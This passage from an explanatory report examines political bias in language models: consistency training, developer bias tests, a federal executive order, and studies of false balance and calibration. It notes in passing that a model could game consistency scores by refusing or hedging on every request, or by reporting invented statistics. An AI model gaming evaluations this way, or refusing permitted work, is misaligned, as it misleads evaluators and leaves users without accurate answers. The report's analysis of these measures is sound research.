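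A calibrator that reads the question could in principle correct directional error by raising confidence in one side's claims and lowering it in the other's. But it could also learn the errors in the human forecasts it copies. For example, Dai and colleagues used Polymarket prices as one source of human forecasts, and Le analyzed market trades and found that political prices stay too close to 50%.

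The forecasting experiments are the closest any of these methods has come to being tested on political questions. No published study seems to report whether these methods improve calibration on contested empirical claims, with separate results for claims that appeal to the left and those that appeal to the right.

### Training for equal treatment

Another approach is to train models to treat the two sides alike. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, May 2026) tested models on 50 pairs of subjects, such as gun control and Second Amendment rights. The researchers made the same request about both subjects in a pair, such as asking a model to argue that Islam is bad and that Christianity is bad, then compared the answers.

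Sentiment consistency measures how similar the rhetoric is in the two answers, and helpfulness consistency is the average helpfulness of the individual answers. The researchers needed both because a model could score well on the first by refusing or hedging every time, and on the second by writing propaganda for whichever side the user requested.

They then trained Alibaba's Qwen3 14B with reinforcement learning on about 1,000 prompts. Half were questions about how good or bad something was, and a judge (Gemini 3.1 Pro) rewarded helpful answers. The other half were requests to "tell me about" a topic. For each of these requests, Gemini had written one answer with a subtle left-wing slant and one with a right-wing slant. The judge placed the new answer on a scale between them, and the reward was highest at the midpoint. To discourage neutral answers that said nothing, the researchers multiplied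 this reward by a second reward for reaching a real conclusion.

| Answer to "tell me about" a topic | Balance | Conclusion | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced, with a real conclusion | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Leans somewhat to one side, with a real conclusion | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Balanced, with an empty conclusion | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Strongly slanted, with a real conclusion | 1 | 3 | 3 |

After training, sentiment consistency rose from 20.9% to 61.5% and helpfulness consistency from 51.6% to 95.1%. Among the leading companies' models, Grok 4.1 Fast scored highest on both measures, at 47.4% and 87.6%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 judged these tests. The trained model also had the highest average score with three other judges.

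Phan and colleagues did not measure factual accuracy, and the reward could discourage it. Suppose the evidence on a topic favours one side, so an accurate summary leans somewhat towards that side. That summary would earn a reward of 6, while one at the midpoint would earn 12. The judge's instructions list false balance as a form of bias, which might prevent some of these errors. The helpfulness instructions also call for specific evidence, such as dates and statistics, but don't require the judge to check it, so an invented statistic could earn the same reward as a real one.

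The paper acknowledges that the midpoint on an issue need not be the consensus position. It says the training maintains consensus positions but reports no test of this. Equal treatment is harder to justify when the evidence is unequal. For example, one of the 50 pairs is veganism and the carnivore diet, and a model asked for evidence that each is good shouldn't necessarily find equally strong evidence for both.

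### What developers measure

OpenAI and Anthropic have published their own tests of political bias. OpenAI's, from October 2025, uses about 500 questions on 100 topics, with wording that ranges from neutral to politically charged. A language model grades each answer for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political position
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
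- covering one side more fully where several views are legitimate
- refusing to engage without good reason

Anthropic's November 2025 test gives a model paired requests from opposite sides of a dispute and checks whether it helps equally with both. It also records refusals and how often the model mentions opposing views. When Phan and colleagues ran this test on models released in 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 91%, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each scored 90%, and Grok 4.3 scored 53%. Consistency training raised Qwen3 14B's score from 82% to 98%.

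Neither company's test checks whether a model's factual claims are true. A model could get a high score on Anthropic's main measure by writing two equally detailed essays, one arguing that human activity warms the climate and the other that it doesn't. That score may be reasonable if the user asked for the best case for each position, but it doesn't measure how confident the model is when someone asks which position is correct.

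Anthropic makes a similar choice in its system prompt (standing instructions that precede each conversation) for Claude Opus 4.7. When a user requests a case for a position, including an empirical one, the prompt instructs the model to end with opposing perspectives or empirical disputes, even if it agrees with the position. This helps users when a serious dispute exists, but otherwise the model may have to present a weak objection as though it mattered. Phan and colleagues found that adding the prompt raised Claude's sentiment consistency from 39.3% to 50.8% but lowered its helpfulness consistency from 64.3% to 52.4%.

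### Truth and neutrality in government contracts

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which sets two principles for the language models that US federal agencies buy. "Truth-seeking" requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" requires them to be nonpartisan and not to manipulate answers in favour of ideological dogmas, which the order says include diversity, equity and inclusion. In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to write these principles into contracts and to ask suppliers for documentation about the models.

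A calibrated model could satisfy both principles, since reporting the evidence accurately favours neither side. The principles conflict if an agency judges neutrality by whether each side receives equal support. The order gives no numerical test for either principle, so a supplier might find equal treatment easier to demonstrate than accuracy.

Counting the arguments a model gives for each side of a factual question can't establish how close its answer is to the truth. In a Washington Post test in June 2026, one model gave mostly left-leaning arguments, while another mostly gave both sides. The second model appears more neutral, and its answers may well be better on questions about values, but on a factual question the first could be closer to the truth.

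### When balance becomes an error

Giving both sides equal weight may be right on a value question, such as whether the minimum wage should rise. But it would mislead someone who asks if human activity is warming the climate, because they need to know how strong the evidence is.

The Brier score shows how much accuracy forced balance can cost. Suppose the evidence gives a claim a 95% chance of being true, but the model presents it as 50-50. Its expected score is

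(0.5 − 0.95)² + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.2025 + 0.0475 = 0.25

An honest report of 95% would have an expected score of 0.0475. The balanced answer scores no better than one from a model with no evidence.

A defender of balance can reply that experts do disagree about many political claims, and that hedging on those claims is accurate. The same arithmetic supports this, since presenting a claim as 95% certain when the evidence leaves it at 50% raises the expected score from 0.25 to 0.4525, the same increase of 0.2025. Too little hedging is also a problem in practice. Fane and Surdeanu found that no model reliably acknowledged disputed facts, and that turning on a model's reasoning mode did more harm than good.

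An answer can explain both sides and still indicate which has better support. On the minimum wage, a model could describe the conflicting studies and rate large job losses as less likely than small ones. Evaluators would need to judge the fairness of the explanation and the accuracy of the stated confidence separately.

Existing measures of hedging rarely show whether a model expressed the right amount of doubt. *Clash of Languages* (2026) scores answers from 1 to 5 by how many caveats and opposing arguments they contain, so a score of 1 could reflect a well-supported answer or an overconfident one. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) includes a better comparison, between controversial and settled topics, but it counts hedging phrases, which doesn't show whether the evidence warranted them.

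*Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (Cheon, 2026) measures false balance most directly, by testing whether a sceptical user could push models towards it. The study collected 135,000 responses from three tuned models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B) on climate change, vaccine safety and evolution. On climate change, false balance was rare and didn't increase when the user expressed doubt. Llama asserted the scientific consensus more strongly, using about three times as many consensus phrases with a strongly sceptical user as with a neutral one. This may be better than retreating from the evidence, but it isn't calibrated, because the user's doubt gives the model no reason to become more certain.

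Llama was less steady on vaccines, where it rebutted myths a little less firmly when the user was sceptical. In a longer climate conversation, with five increasingly sceptical messages, its statements of fact weakened while its corrections of myths grew stronger. The average hardly moved, so neither change would have been visible from the average alone.

Cheon did not test the base versions of these models, so the results can't show whether tuning made false balance more or less common. Tam found that tuning replaced partisan text with balanced text in the same Llama model, and that shift could produce false balance on other questions. The evidence on climate change, vaccines and evolution is also overwhelming, and the models' training data probably included many firm statements of the consensus. A claim with an 80% chance of being true would be a harder test, because the model would have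 to favour one side while still expressing uncertainty.
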